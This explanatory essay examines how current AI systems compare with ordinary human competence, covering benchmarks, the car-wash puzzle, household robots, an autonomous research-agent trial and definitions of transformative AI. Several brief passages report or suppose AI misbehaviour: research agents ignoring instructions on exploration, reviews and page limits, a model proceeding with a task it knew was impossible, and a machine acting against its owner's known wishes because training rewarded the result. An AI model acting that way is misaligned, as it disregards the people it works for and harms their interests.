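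Unequal preparation can also skew a comparison. In one study, people beat language models on sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as the people or better. The Ayumu experiment had the same flaw, but there the humans lacked training.

A model may also need more computation to reach the right answer. Researchers asked an experimental model to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars "but had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". The model could repeat its internal processing before answering. After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", and after more it favoured "glow sticks", the correct answer. It learned nothing new in between, so the first answer was poor evidence that it couldn't solve the problem.

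The danger is that this approach lets people explain away any failure. A dispute over letter puzzles illustrates the problem. If ABC becomes ABE, then MNO should become MNQ, because the last letter moves two places. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that LLMs could match or beat the average person at various problems like this. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, so the model had to use an unfamiliar order. Performance fell, and they concluded that LLMs lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group answered that the shuffled puzzles require counting positions, which LLMs do badly without a tool such as a program that runs code.

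One way to settle the matter is to help the model only with counting. If it then solves the puzzles, counting was the obstacle, and if it still fails, Lewis and Mitchell have the better explanation. What counts as "ideal conditions" must also have some limit, since a tool that solved the analogies itself would make any system look competent. Someone who has to use the model without such help will care about its performance, whatever its competence.

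### Successes by another method

The opposite error, which Millière and Rathkopf call "mechanistic chauvinism", is to dismiss a success because the method isn't human. Suppose a neural network learns a general procedure for adding numbers that differs from the one people use. If the procedure works on sums the network has never seen, the network can add. A network that had only memorised millions of sums couldn't add, because it would have no answer to a new one. As in Block's example, the important distinction is between a general method and a stored list.

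Millière and Rathkopf consider the objection that human thought is the only proper standard for judging LLMs, since humans are the only undisputed case of thinking with language and LLMs learn from human writing. They accept human thought as a starting point for research, but warn against including facts about brains in the definition of an ability, because that would rule out silicon computers regardless of what experiments showed.

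Both errors are forms of anthropocentric bias, which means judging another kind of mind by features that humans merely happen to have. Buckner's *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* (2013) describes several forms of this bias in animal research. Researchers may choose tasks at which people excel, value only the animals that behave like us, or insist that a vague psychological term applies only at the human level. When people also exaggerate the human level, Buckner calls the bias "anthropofabulation".

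His main example is theory of mind, the ability to represent what others perceive or believe. Chimpanzees often respond correctly to what a rival can see when they compete for food, but mostly fail when they have to cooperate. Sceptics, led by Daniel Povinelli, say that this isn't a real theory of mind, which would require reasoning about mental states in very different situations. Yet Povinelli concedes that people don't rely on that ability in most everyday dealings with one another. A name for the more demanding ability may still be useful, but researchers who apply that name should test people by the same standard.

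In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner applies the idea to neural networks. He complains that critics examine a machine's results closely but rarely ask how the human results were chosen or scored. The same complaint could apply to ARC Prize's figure of 100% for humans.

### Does intelligence need a body?

Eddy Keming Chen and his co-authors argue in a *Nature* article that current LLMs have general intelligence. They consider requiring a body for intelligence another example of anthropocentric bias. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they point out that the physicist Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and that this didn't diminish his intelligence. They add that we would also attribute intelligence to an alien that spoke to us only by radio.

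Will Conner, who commented on the Daily Nous article, objected that Hawking was an embodied person who pursued his own aims with the help of technology, and so was nothing like a brain in a vat. Conner also thought the alien might be intelligent without being generally intelligent.

A more serious difficulty is that Hawking had learned through a body. He grew up walking, writing and handling objects, and was 21 when doctors diagnosed the disease that later paralysed him. His life shows that a person can remain intelligent after losing nearly all movement, but not that a mind could have acquired that intelligence without a body.

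Children with severe spinal muscular atrophy are a better test. Some never crawl or walk, but their intelligence is generally normal, so people don't seem to need much movement of their own to develop it. But these children still see, hear and feel, and other people respond to them. Their case fits a version of the requirement that Conner found plausible, that general intelligence needs feedback from its surroundings and the ability to adapt to it. A body is one way to get feedback, but a program can also get it by playing a game or running code and seeing what happens.

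Human cases can't show whether text alone would be enough, because nobody grows up with only text. An LLM may also depend on bodies indirectly, since people with bodies wrote the text it learned from.

Daniel Story, another commenter, noticed a tension in Chen and colleagues' argument. They define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, then call it biased to require the ones that involve movement. They could reply that controlling a body isn't a cognitive task, but then their conclusion depends on which tasks they count as cognitive. The blog post *Turing cycles* describes human-level intelligence as a "complicated grab bag of abilities". If that is right, asking which abilities need a body is more useful than asking whether intelligence as a whole does, since riding a bicycle obviously needs one and proving a theorem probably doesn't.

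### Success without understanding

Chen and colleagues point out that we infer whether other people understand from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. They think we should judge machines the same way.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also commenting at Daily Nous, rejects the comparison. He argues that we can make the inference about people because we know they produce their answers in roughly the way we do. A shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but if she knew many people were making convincing imitations, she would be right to look more closely. In Maudlin's view, it is relevant evidence that engineers built a machine and that it never grew up or went to school, and using that evidence isn't a bias.

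Maudlin is right that a correct answer is weaker evidence of intelligence when it comes from a model that may have seen the question in training than when it comes from a person who certainly hasn't. But this is a reason to test the model on new problems and study how it works, and the results could support the claim that it is intelligent. Maudlin also says LLMs prove that an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being larger than the universe. That assumes LLMs are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

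Block gives an example of success without understanding that needs no giant table. Jones amazes everyone by playing two chess grandmasters at once, but he copies each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other, so they are really playing each other. Jones may barely know the rules. If one grandmaster leaves, he has no moves to copy and is exposed. Many successes without understanding depend on the situation in this way, and a tester who keeps changing the situation will find them. So the goal criterion is stronger than it looks if the goals and situations are varied and new.

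Chen and colleagues say that a system has a model of the world if it can predict what would happen in different circumstances. This criterion still admits too much in principle. Block's machine could answer every question about what would happen in an hour's conversation without working anything out, because its programmers have already written the replies.

The simplest repair is a limited condition on the process, requiring the system to work out its answers itself and not just retrieve ones that somebody else worked out. This excludes Block's machine and Jones, while Martians, jays and a network with its own way of adding can qualify. Systems can meet the condition to different degrees, since everyone relies partly on remembered answers. The condition is also compatible with Chollet's emphasis on learning new skills.

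Searle would not accept this repair, because the man in his Chinese room carries out a process and yet, Searle argues, the symbols mean nothing to him. Researchers can test for meaning if it consists in being able to use the symbols to explain, plan and correct mistakes in the world, but no test of ability will settle the matter if meaning requires a conscious experience of understanding.

### Consciousness

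A conscious being has experiences, such as feeling pain or seeing red. A machine's behaviour could give us excellent evidence that it is intelligent but almost none about whether it has such experiences. Block describes an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam about people who feel pain but have no tendency to show it. We can just as easily imagine perfect actors who show every sign of pain and feel none. It is much harder to imagine someone who pretends perfectly to be intelligent but isn't, because the pretence would itself take intelligence unless someone else had prepared all the answers.

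## How present systems compare with ordinary human competence

Nearly every healthy adult can find a mug in a stranger's kitchen, remember on Friday what a neighbour asked on Monday, notice that a friend is upset and carry a full laundry basket downstairs. Everyday competence includes the common sense, lasting memory, social sense and skill with physical objects that these tasks require.

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak doubted in an interview in the 2000s that a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Adams and colleagues suggested in 2012 that this task could serve as a test for AGI with a body. Because the house is unfamiliar, the robot has to find the kitchen, the coffee and a mug, and work out how the machine operates. In January 2024 the company Figure showed a robot making coffee after training on about ten hours of video, but the robot only had to put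 a capsule into a machine that stood ready in front of it.

In 2005, Nils Nilsson, an AI pioneer at Stanford, proposed the employment test, which would measure progress by the share of ordinary human jobs that machines could do acceptably. Most jobs require both everyday competence and training. A nurse, for example, has to know about drugs and also notice that a patient is frightened. A large collection of specialist machines could also pass the test, although Nilsson hoped for systems that could learn new jobs as people do.

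Neither test tells an engineer much about why a machine fails. Newer proposals divide ability into parts and score each one.

### Ten abilities and a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over about a century by studying which test scores rise and fall together. The theory puts a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

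Hendrycks and colleagues score a system out of 10 on each of ten broad abilities, and they count a system that scores 100 as an AGI. They describe tasks instead of fixing a set of questions, so anyone can assess a system by hand. On one kind of reasoning puzzle, for example, a system earns no points if it does worse than the average person, half the points if it does better, and full points from the 90th percentile up.

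| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

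Hendrycks and colleagues call this profile "jagged", meaning very uneven compared with human ability. The word became popular after a 2023 experiment in which management consultants used GPT-4. GPT-4 improved their work on many tasks but made them more likely to get one carefully chosen task wrong. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, also calls present AI jagged because it is superhuman in some ways and subhuman in others.

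GPT-5 earned 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, literacy and mathematics, but only 28 of the 70 points for everything else, so its total depends heavily on the weights. If those three school-like abilities made up half the total, GPT-5 would score about 68%, and if they were excluded it would score 40%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that although psychologists developed the theory independently of AI, the weights and the adaptation of the tests to machines are choices that somebody has to disclose and defend. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable.

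The standard is also higher than everyday competence in some respects and lower in others. Most adults couldn't answer the sample questions about a calculus integral or the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% represents mastery of everything tested, not just a college degree. But they leave out touch and movement because they want to measure the mind rather than its sensors and motors. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one standard version of the theory lists 16 broad abilities, including several for touch, smell and movement.

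Human tests can miss everyday competence because their designers usually drop questions that everybody answers correctly, since these can't distinguish one person from another. A theory based on differences between people therefore tends to overlook abilities that nearly everyone has. Hendrycks and colleagues partly make up for this by adding questions such as what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete. GPT-5 earned full points for common sense, which suggests that these questions were too easy to reveal the mistakes described below.

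The scores are from October 2025, and newer models would probably do better. In August 2026, the definition's website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. At least one of GPT-5's zeros no longer seems to hold for newer models. GPT-5 scored zero for adapting to rules that change without warning. Hendrycks and colleagues relate this ability to ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that GPT-6 Astra has since played about as efficiently as people.

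### What an average hides

The total of 57% is an arithmetic mean, so strong scores make up for weak ones. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% and still have a form of amnesia. Such a system might resemble Henry Molaison, who developed amnesia after surgeons removed part of his brain in 1953 to treat his epilepsy. He could hold a conversation and had an above-average IQ, but he formed almost no lasting memories of new events and could not live alone.

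A geometric mean doesn't allow this kind of compensation. It multiplies the $n$ scores together and takes the $n$th root, so a single zero makes the whole result zero. With each of GPT-5's scores as a percentage,

$$\sqrt[10]{90 \times 100 \times 100 \times 70 \times 40 \times 0 \times 40 \times 40 \times 60 \times 30} = 0$$

If GPT-5's score for storing memories rose from 0 to 30%, the arithmetic mean of its scores would rise from 57% to 60%, but the geometric mean would rise from zero to about 54%.

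Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, places both means on one scale:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

$s_i$ is the score for ability $i$, and $p$ controls how far strong scores can make up for weak ones. The formula gives the arithmetic mean at $p = 1$, the geometric mean as $p$ approaches 0, and the harmonic mean, which weak scores pull down even more, at $p = -1$. The table below shows the results for two systems with two abilities each.

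| $p$ | Scores of 90 and 10 | Scores of 50 and 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 50 |
| 0 | 30 | 50 |
| −0.5 | 22.5 | 50 |
| −1 | 18 | 50 |

Fourati then averages the results over every value of $p$ from −1 to 1. The uneven system gets about 31.5 and the balanced one gets 50. By this measure GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%. (Fourati used an earlier total of 58% for GPT-5.)

The formula divides by zero when $p$ is negative and a score is zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth. His geometric mean for GPT-5 is therefore 16% rather than zero. The choice of one millionth is arbitrary, and a value a thousand times smaller would lower the mean to about 8%.

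A bigger difficulty is deciding which abilities a system must have. Fourati also applied the geometric mean to the parts of each ability. GPT-5's score for auditory processing then fell from 60% to almost nothing, because it had earned no points for rhythm, musical judgement or telling speech sounds apart, despite full points for transcribing speech. By the same method, a person who couldn't keep a beat would score almost nothing for hearing. The strict means make sense only for abilities that a system can't do without, which probably include lasting memory but not musical judgement.

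Fourati argues that 24% is more realistic than 58% because GPT-5 Pro scored about 18% on ARC-AGI-2. This is weak support, since the two percentages measure different things and could easily be close by coincidence.

### Can notes count as memory?

To test long-term storage, Hendrycks and colleagues give a system something to remember, such as a phone number, a short story or several faces with names. They then ask about it in a new session, after the equivalent of 48 hours of other experience, with external tools turned off. GPT-5 earned no points on any part of this test. But many agents now keep notes outside the model, so it isn't obvious that the ability is missing in practice.

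Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". A model can keep a lot of material in its context, but this takes a lot of computation, strains its attention mechanism and doesn't extend to weeks of experience. It can also retrieve facts by searching a database, but they don't consider this a substitute for memory built from experience. They suggest adding a component that continually adjusts some of the model's weights.

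It's hard to distinguish an ability from a workaround. Hendrycks and colleagues let GPT-5 write out its reasoning before it answered some of the questions, which uses its strength in writing to make up for weaknesses in logic. They did not allow saved notes. Burnell and colleagues are more permissive about memory. They argue that the mechanisms of human memory may be irrelevant to machines, so researchers should measure how well a system keeps track of information over time, however it does so.

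The permissive view seems better for everyday competence, because a client cares whether an assistant remembers her preferences, not where it stores them. Some of Hendrycks and colleagues' tasks would show whether notes are enough, since they require a system to apply a preference unprompted after a week or to say which of two conversations came first. The score of zero is good evidence about GPT-5 without aids, but weak evidence about a 2026 agent that keeps notes.

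### A sample of real adults

Burnell and colleagues' framework, published by Google DeepMind in March 2026, also has ten faculties, but they are a different ten. Eight are building blocks:

- perception;
- generation, which means producing speech, text or actions;
- attention;
- learning;
- memory;
- reasoning;
- metacognition, or knowledge and control of one's own thinking;
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting an impulse.

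The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the building blocks. Motor control comes under generation, so the framework covers physical skill. Speed is important too, but Burnell and colleagues would measure it separately.

One proposal is to test each system on private tasks that an independent group has checked. A representative sample of adults would do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Researchers could then report, for example, that a system has a better memory than 60% of the sample.

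This standard differs from the "well-educated adult", an ideal person with high marks in everything. A real sample includes adults who have forgotten their algebra or misread the instructions, so it would show how often people fail. That rate is essential for deciding whether a machine's failure is unusual. The sample still leaves out adults who didn't finish secondary school, nearly all of whom can make coffee and look after a child.

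If every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, roughly the average for human mental tests, and scores follow a bell curve, only one person in 11 would be above the median on all ten faculties. A system that falls slightly below the median on one faculty is therefore like most people. A score so low that hardly anyone in the sample shares it is a better sign that a system lacks everyday competence.

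Burnell and colleagues published no scores for real systems. They think existing tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition have large gaps, and that many good tests of other abilities are public, so the answers may be in models' training data. For now, evidence about how systems perform on ordinary tasks has to come from separate experiments.

### Walking to the car wash

Early in 2026 a Mastodon user who wanted to wash his car asked four chatbots whether he should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that all four told him to walk. The puzzle is essentially the same as Weeraman's question about the repair shop, because in both cases the car has to make the trip.

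In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich tried the question on models more systematically for Opper, a company that sells access to them. On a single attempt, 11 of the 53 models correctly chose to drive. When Wunderlich asked each model ten times, only five were right every time, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 33 were wrong every time. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten. Perplexity's Sonar Pro sometimes gave the right answer with the bizarre argument that walking burns calories, and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving.

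Of 10,000 people who answered the same question online, only 71.5% chose to drive, so GPT-5 was about as reliable as the average respondent and seven models did better. Some respondents were surely careless, since they only had to press one of two buttons. But for random choices to explain every wrong answer, about 57% of respondents would have had to choose at random, so it seems more likely that many people made the same mistake as the models. In practice, they might have noticed the mistake on the way to the garage, which a chatbot can't do.

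Several experiments suggest why models fail:

- **Distance.** *The Model Says Walk* (2026) tested seven models with the car wash 100 metres away, and six preferred walking on all six wordings of the question. As the distance grew, these six switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The need to take the car made driving more likely, but it didn't settle the question as it should at any distance.
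- **The surrounding instructions.** *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 100 trials when its only instructions were to follow a short reasoning framework. When the same framework was part of a longer set of instructions written for a commercial product, the model was right in none of 20 trials.
- **Knowledge that goes unused.** Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, found that models could often state the relevant common sense once the distracting task was gone. This fits Millière and Rathkopf's distinction between performance and competence.

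Wu and colleagues wrote 1,145 questions with similar traps, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, lighting a cigarette lighter 50 metres under water or paying with a photograph of banknotes. Each question includes numbers that can prompt the model to start calculating. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. GPT-5.5 managed 45.5%, and eight models were below 30%. On 44% of the questions, GLM-5.1 recognised that the task was impossible but went ahead with it anyway.

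These figures don't show how often models fail in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues selected questions that had fooled a strong model. They also counted an answer as a failure if the model did the calculation before pointing out the problem. A person might do badly under those rules too, and without human scores it's impossible to say how much worse the models are.

On the original car-wash question, the gap has closed for the best models but not for all of them. In a later poll by Opper, with slightly different wording, all six models, including GPT-5.4, answered correctly that one should take the car. In another Opper poll, *I Want to Wash My Car*, 22 of 35 models still recommended walking. Success on this question is becoming less informative because the question is now famous. One of the six correct answers in the smaller poll mentioned the "AI car wash test" and explained how models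 usually fail it. Performance on new questions with the same kind of trap is better evidence of common sense.

### Computers and kitchens

Using a computer is an ordinary skill for most office workers, and AI systems have quickly become better at it. OSWorld, a benchmark that Tianbao Xie and colleagues released in 2024, has 369 tasks in real programs, such as correcting a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting. People completed about 72% of them, and the best model at the time completed about 12%. In February 2026 Anthropic reported 72.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. This score is only roughly comparable with the human one, because Anthropic used a corrected version of the test and the people took the original, but the large gap of 2024 had closed.

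Scores on OSWorld 2.0, a newer benchmark, need more care because full completion and partial credit are not comparable. An agent that got nine out of ten steps right on every task would score 90% with partial credit and 0% for full completion. Partial credit is a good way to see whether agents are improving, but somebody who needs to submit an expenses claim wants to know how often the agent finishes it correctly. A fair comparison with people also has to score people and agents by the same rule.

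Household robots are much further behind. The winning program in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition with 50 simulated household tasks, scored about 26%, including partial credit. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model still made frequent mistakes in real homes, which add complications such as slippery plates, pets and drawers that stick. When the company 1X began taking orders for its $20,000 home robot NEO in October 2025, it planned to have human operators guide the robot remotely through chores it hadn't learned.

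These results are a year old, so robots in late 2026 can do at least this much and may do more. None of the results would meet Wozniak's test of making coffee in an unfamiliar house. Almost any adult who drinks coffee could pass it, though they might have to search the cupboards.

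## Whether everyday human competence is needed

How much a machine's lack of everyday competence matters depends on the purpose. A robot that can't make coffee in a stranger's kitchen may still be worth buying, and it may still be dangerous. A customer may only want a useful tool, while an employer may want to replace a worker altogether. People who worry about the long-term effects of AI ask whether a machine with such gaps could transform society or do enormous harm.

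### Useful machines with large gaps

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people are very useful without being general, so an AI needn't be general to be useful. Even if that is right, it doesn't show that an AI can be useful without everyday competence, because nearly all people have it.

An AI system can be valuable without everyday human competence. AlphaFold can't hold a conversation or find a mug, yet many biologists rely on its predictions, which are useful whether or not it counts as intelligent. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quoted by R&D World, calls a later version, AlphaFold 3, his favourite example of any AI ever built, and adds, "Maybe we don't need AGI right now."

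AlphaFold is valuable only because a biologist chooses the protein, notices when a prediction looks odd and runs the experiment. The program doesn't need everyday competence as long as somebody in the laboratory has it.

The arrangement works as long as checking the machine's output is cheap. Suppose a task takes a person $T$ minutes, checking the machine's answer takes $c$ minutes, and the answer is right with probability $p$. If the person redoes the task whenever the answer is wrong, the expected time is $c + (1-p)T$, so the machine saves time only if

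$$c < pT$$

If a task takes a person one hour and a machine gets it right 70% of the time, using the machine saves time only if checking its work takes less than 42 minutes. If checking takes 10 minutes, the expected total is 28 minutes. If it takes 50, the expected total is 68, and the person would finish sooner working alone.

Checking AI output already takes heavy users a lot of time. In October 2026 Anthropic published a study of its own workforce. According to the Russian technology site ixbt.com, the study estimated that reading everything Claude produced in interactive sessions could take some teams more than half the working week. People can leave some of that output unread, but then they are trusting that it contains no foolish mistakes.

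### One weak step in twenty

The case for everyday competence is stronger when a job has many steps and all of them must go right. Imagine a job with twenty steps and a machine that succeeds 99% of the time at nineteen of them but only 20% of the time at the other. If success at one step doesn't affect success at the next, the machine completes the whole job with probability

$$0.99^{19} \times 0.20 \approx 0.17$$

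If a person does the weak step without error, the probability rises to $0.99^{19}$, or about 83%.

A person who gets each step right 98% of the time would finish the job about 67% of the time. She is slightly worse than the machine at nineteen of the twenty steps but completes about four times as many jobs. Perfecting the machine's nineteen strong steps would raise its success rate only from 17% to 20%, whereas improving its weak step from 20% to 60% would raise its success rate to 50%.

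These figures assume that nobody can repeat a failed step. If the machine could tell that the weak step had failed and try again without penalty, ten attempts would give it an 89% chance at that step and a 74% chance of finishing the job. Programs that write code benefit from this, because they can run a test and see an error message. A household robot that has filled the sugar bowl with salt gets no error message, so it needs some everyday competence just to notice the mistake.

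Weak links also limit speed. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the overall speed-up when only part of a process gets faster:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

Here $f$ is the share of the original time that the faster part took, and $s$ is how many times as fast it has become. If writing code takes 36% of the time needed to release a program, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, releases will come out about 1.3 times as fast. Even if writing code took no time, releases would come out less than 1.6 times as fast.

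Software companies seem to have run into this limit. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code, which the company called a textbook case of Amdahl's law. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in September 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads.

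But reviewing code and working out which program people would want to download are both skilled work. Although the figures show that the slowest part of a process limits its overall speed, they don't show that this part is usually something every adult can do.

### Replacing a person in a whole job

The argument that a machine needs everyday competence to replace a worker has three premises. A job includes everything the worker must do to get the result, not just the tasks in the job description. Most jobs include some work that requires everyday competence, such as noticing that a customer has misunderstood or remembering what the manager said last week. If the machine fails at that work and nobody else does it, the job doesn't get done.

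The second premise is true of most jobs as people now do them, but employers can change the job. Early telephone operators had to understand what a caller wanted and connect the right wires. The automatic exchanges that replaced them had no everyday competence and couldn't understand speech. Telephone companies gave callers a dial and a directory, so callers did the part that required understanding and the machine only had to count electrical pulses.

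Employers can also have a few people do the steps that machines do badly. If that step in the twenty-step job takes 5% of the working time, one person could in principle do it for twenty machines. The firm would need far fewer workers for the same output, even though no machine could do the whole job alone. In practice the saving would be smaller, because someone who does only one step has to find out what happened in the others.

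Recent surveys are consistent with this pattern. For *Working with AI*, published in November 2026, Anthropic interviewed 58 of its business customers, ranging from dentists' offices to hedge funds. According to a Japanese-language summary by HeadTopics, employees had lost jobs to automation at only two of the firms, but about two-thirds of the firms said they had hired fewer people because of AI. Ten said they had hired more. The shares may be quite different among firms that aren't Anthropic customers.

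Beginners' share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% in January 2025 to 9% in June 2026, although its technical teams kept growing. The company was also expanding and reorganising, and its study doesn't claim that AI was the only cause.

The study also found that AI created a lot of new work for people. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for someone to give instructions, make a decision or approve a step. The share of interactive sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. An agent that could make more ordinary decisions itself would wait less, provided people could trust those decisions.

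A machine therefore needs everyday competence to take over a job as it stands, but not to reduce the number of people employed. The question of whether AI will "replace" accountants could refer to either, so it needs to specify which.

### Research without a supervisor

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could do a whole research project. It used the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tables of data is used on data unlike its training data.

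Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, including a one-day extension. It also had $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing credits, and open access to the web. The original authors then graded the results on the conference's scale from 1 to 6. One paper got a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The engineering went very well. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. Nine of the eleven collaborators who predicted how this would go wrongly expected an endless loop of errors. People had to step in for one software bug, the extension and a request to rewrite the papers more readably.

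The agents' failures were in deciding what to do. One agent had planned about 42 hours of open-ended exploration but chose a method after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours because of small tests that couldn't have shown whether the ideas would work. An AI reviewer that the agents could consult found many of the faults that the human experts later identified, and it never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of review. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats rather than starting again.

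Some of these failures have little to do with everyday competence. Knowing how much evidence a top conference expects is a professional skill that most adults lack. But other failures would annoy any employer. The agents ignored rules about how long to explore and how often to seek reviews. They went over the nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected both papers without review. They finished with more than half their money unspent, even though they could see the balance and had instructions to use it.

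Two projects are too few to establish how often agents fail. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software around the model, and nearly all the same problems appeared, so the problems probably aren't specific to one company's model. They plan to test newer models, which may well do better. For now, the experiment is good evidence that an agent can do most steps of a job very well and still fail at the job as a whole.

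### Ordinary surprises and unstated wishes

Work without supervision brings surprises. A delivery robot may meet a wedding party blocking the pavement, a child who wants a ride or a gate that someone has tied shut with string. Each of these is rare, but there are a great many kinds. If a robot could meet 500 kinds of unusual situation, and each had a one in 1,000 chance of occurring on a given day, it would meet at least one on about 39% of days:

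$$1 - 0.999^{500} \approx 0.39$$

Engineers could write a rule for any one of the 500, but they can't list them all in advance. People cope because common sense covers situations that nobody has prepared them for. Marcus argues that current systems often have trouble with things unlike those they were trained on, a point he says he has been making since 1998. GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games shows that systems don't always have this trouble, but a system gets much less feedback on a pavement than in a game.

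One alternative is to remove surprises from the robot's environment. A warehouse that keeps people out can run on robots that would be useless in a street. Another is to have the robot stop and call for help. This is often sensible, but the robot must first recognise that the situation is unusual, and one that treats a sleeping dog as an ordinary obstacle will push it aside without calling anyone.

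Common sense also matters for following instructions safely, because people leave most of their wishes unsaid. Someone who asks an assistant to clear her desk doesn't add that it shouldn't throw away her passport. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues gave the example of a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way, which its instructions allow but its owner doesn't want.

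To avoid this, a machine has to predict the side effects of its actions and judge which of them the person would mind. It also has to recognise when it is too unsure to go ahead without asking. All of this takes knowledge of ordinary life, for example that vases break, that passports are hard to replace and that people care about both.

Designers can make a machine safer by limiting what it can do instead of giving it common sense, but the limits also make it less useful. A chess engine is safe without any common sense because it can only suggest moves. Permissions, spending limits and an undo button can likewise make many office agents fairly safe. But an assistant that can arrange a whole house move needs access to money, keys and other people's time, and nobody can list in advance every way of misusing them.

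However, common sense isn't enough for safety. A con artist understands very well what people want and uses that understanding against them. A machine could also correctly predict that its owner would object to an action, but take the action anyway because its training had rewarded the result. Safe delegation therefore requires a machine that both understands people's wishes and acts on them, and better everyday competence helps only with the understanding.

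### A definition by effects

A machine could have very large effects without being able to replace a person completely. Karnofsky (2016) introduced the term "transformative AI" in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He defined it as AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition depends on a system's effect on the world, so a system can qualify without human-like feelings and even "despite lacking many abilities humans have".

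Karnofsky wanted to include systems that outperform people in only a few fields, if those fields matter enough. An AI that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up science enormously and still be unable to cook a meal. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) makes a related criticism of terms such as "AGI" and "human-level AI" for implying that human-like or sufficiently general systems are the ones most worth worrying about.

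The term has its own ambiguity. As the paper's abstract points out, some people use "transformative" for changes on the scale of electricity, while others mean something as drastic as the industrial revolution. Karnofsky meant the second. He also gave a more detailed definition, under which a system or technology counts if it meets at least one of three conditions:

- AI systems could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that drives such a transition.
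- AI systems could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, unaided and at a similar cost to people.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology centred on AI becomes the main driver of such a transition.

The conditions differ in how much everyday competence they require. The second requires a great deal, since the world's jobs include farming, cooking, nursing and driving. The first requires less, but "everything human scientists do" includes laboratory work and the judgement that Kirgis and colleagues found missing. Only the third could clearly apply to a system with no everyday competence. For example, a program that only recognised faces and matched them with records could give a government immense power if officials decided how to use it.

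Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI more precisely in order to forecast when it might arrive. Her *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system. In an interview, Filan's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she explained that AI is transformative if it makes economic growth ten times as fast, so the world economy doubles in two and a half years instead of 25. Annual growth would rise from about 2.8% to about 32%.

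Cotra's reference point was a "virtual human", a program that could do a remote worker's job about as well, as quickly and as cheaply as a person. She thought this would be enough for transformation but not quite necessary. A transformative model could be superhuman at some things and have gaps elsewhere, and might be somewhat less capable than a person overall.

She roughly estimated that a model that didn't have to match a whole person might need about a tenth of the computing power of a human brain. But she also expected engineers' designs to be perhaps a hundred times less efficient than evolution's, so her central estimate was ten times the brain's computing power. Both adjustments are guesses, as she would readily agree, since her estimates of the total computation for training spanned about 22 orders of magnitude.

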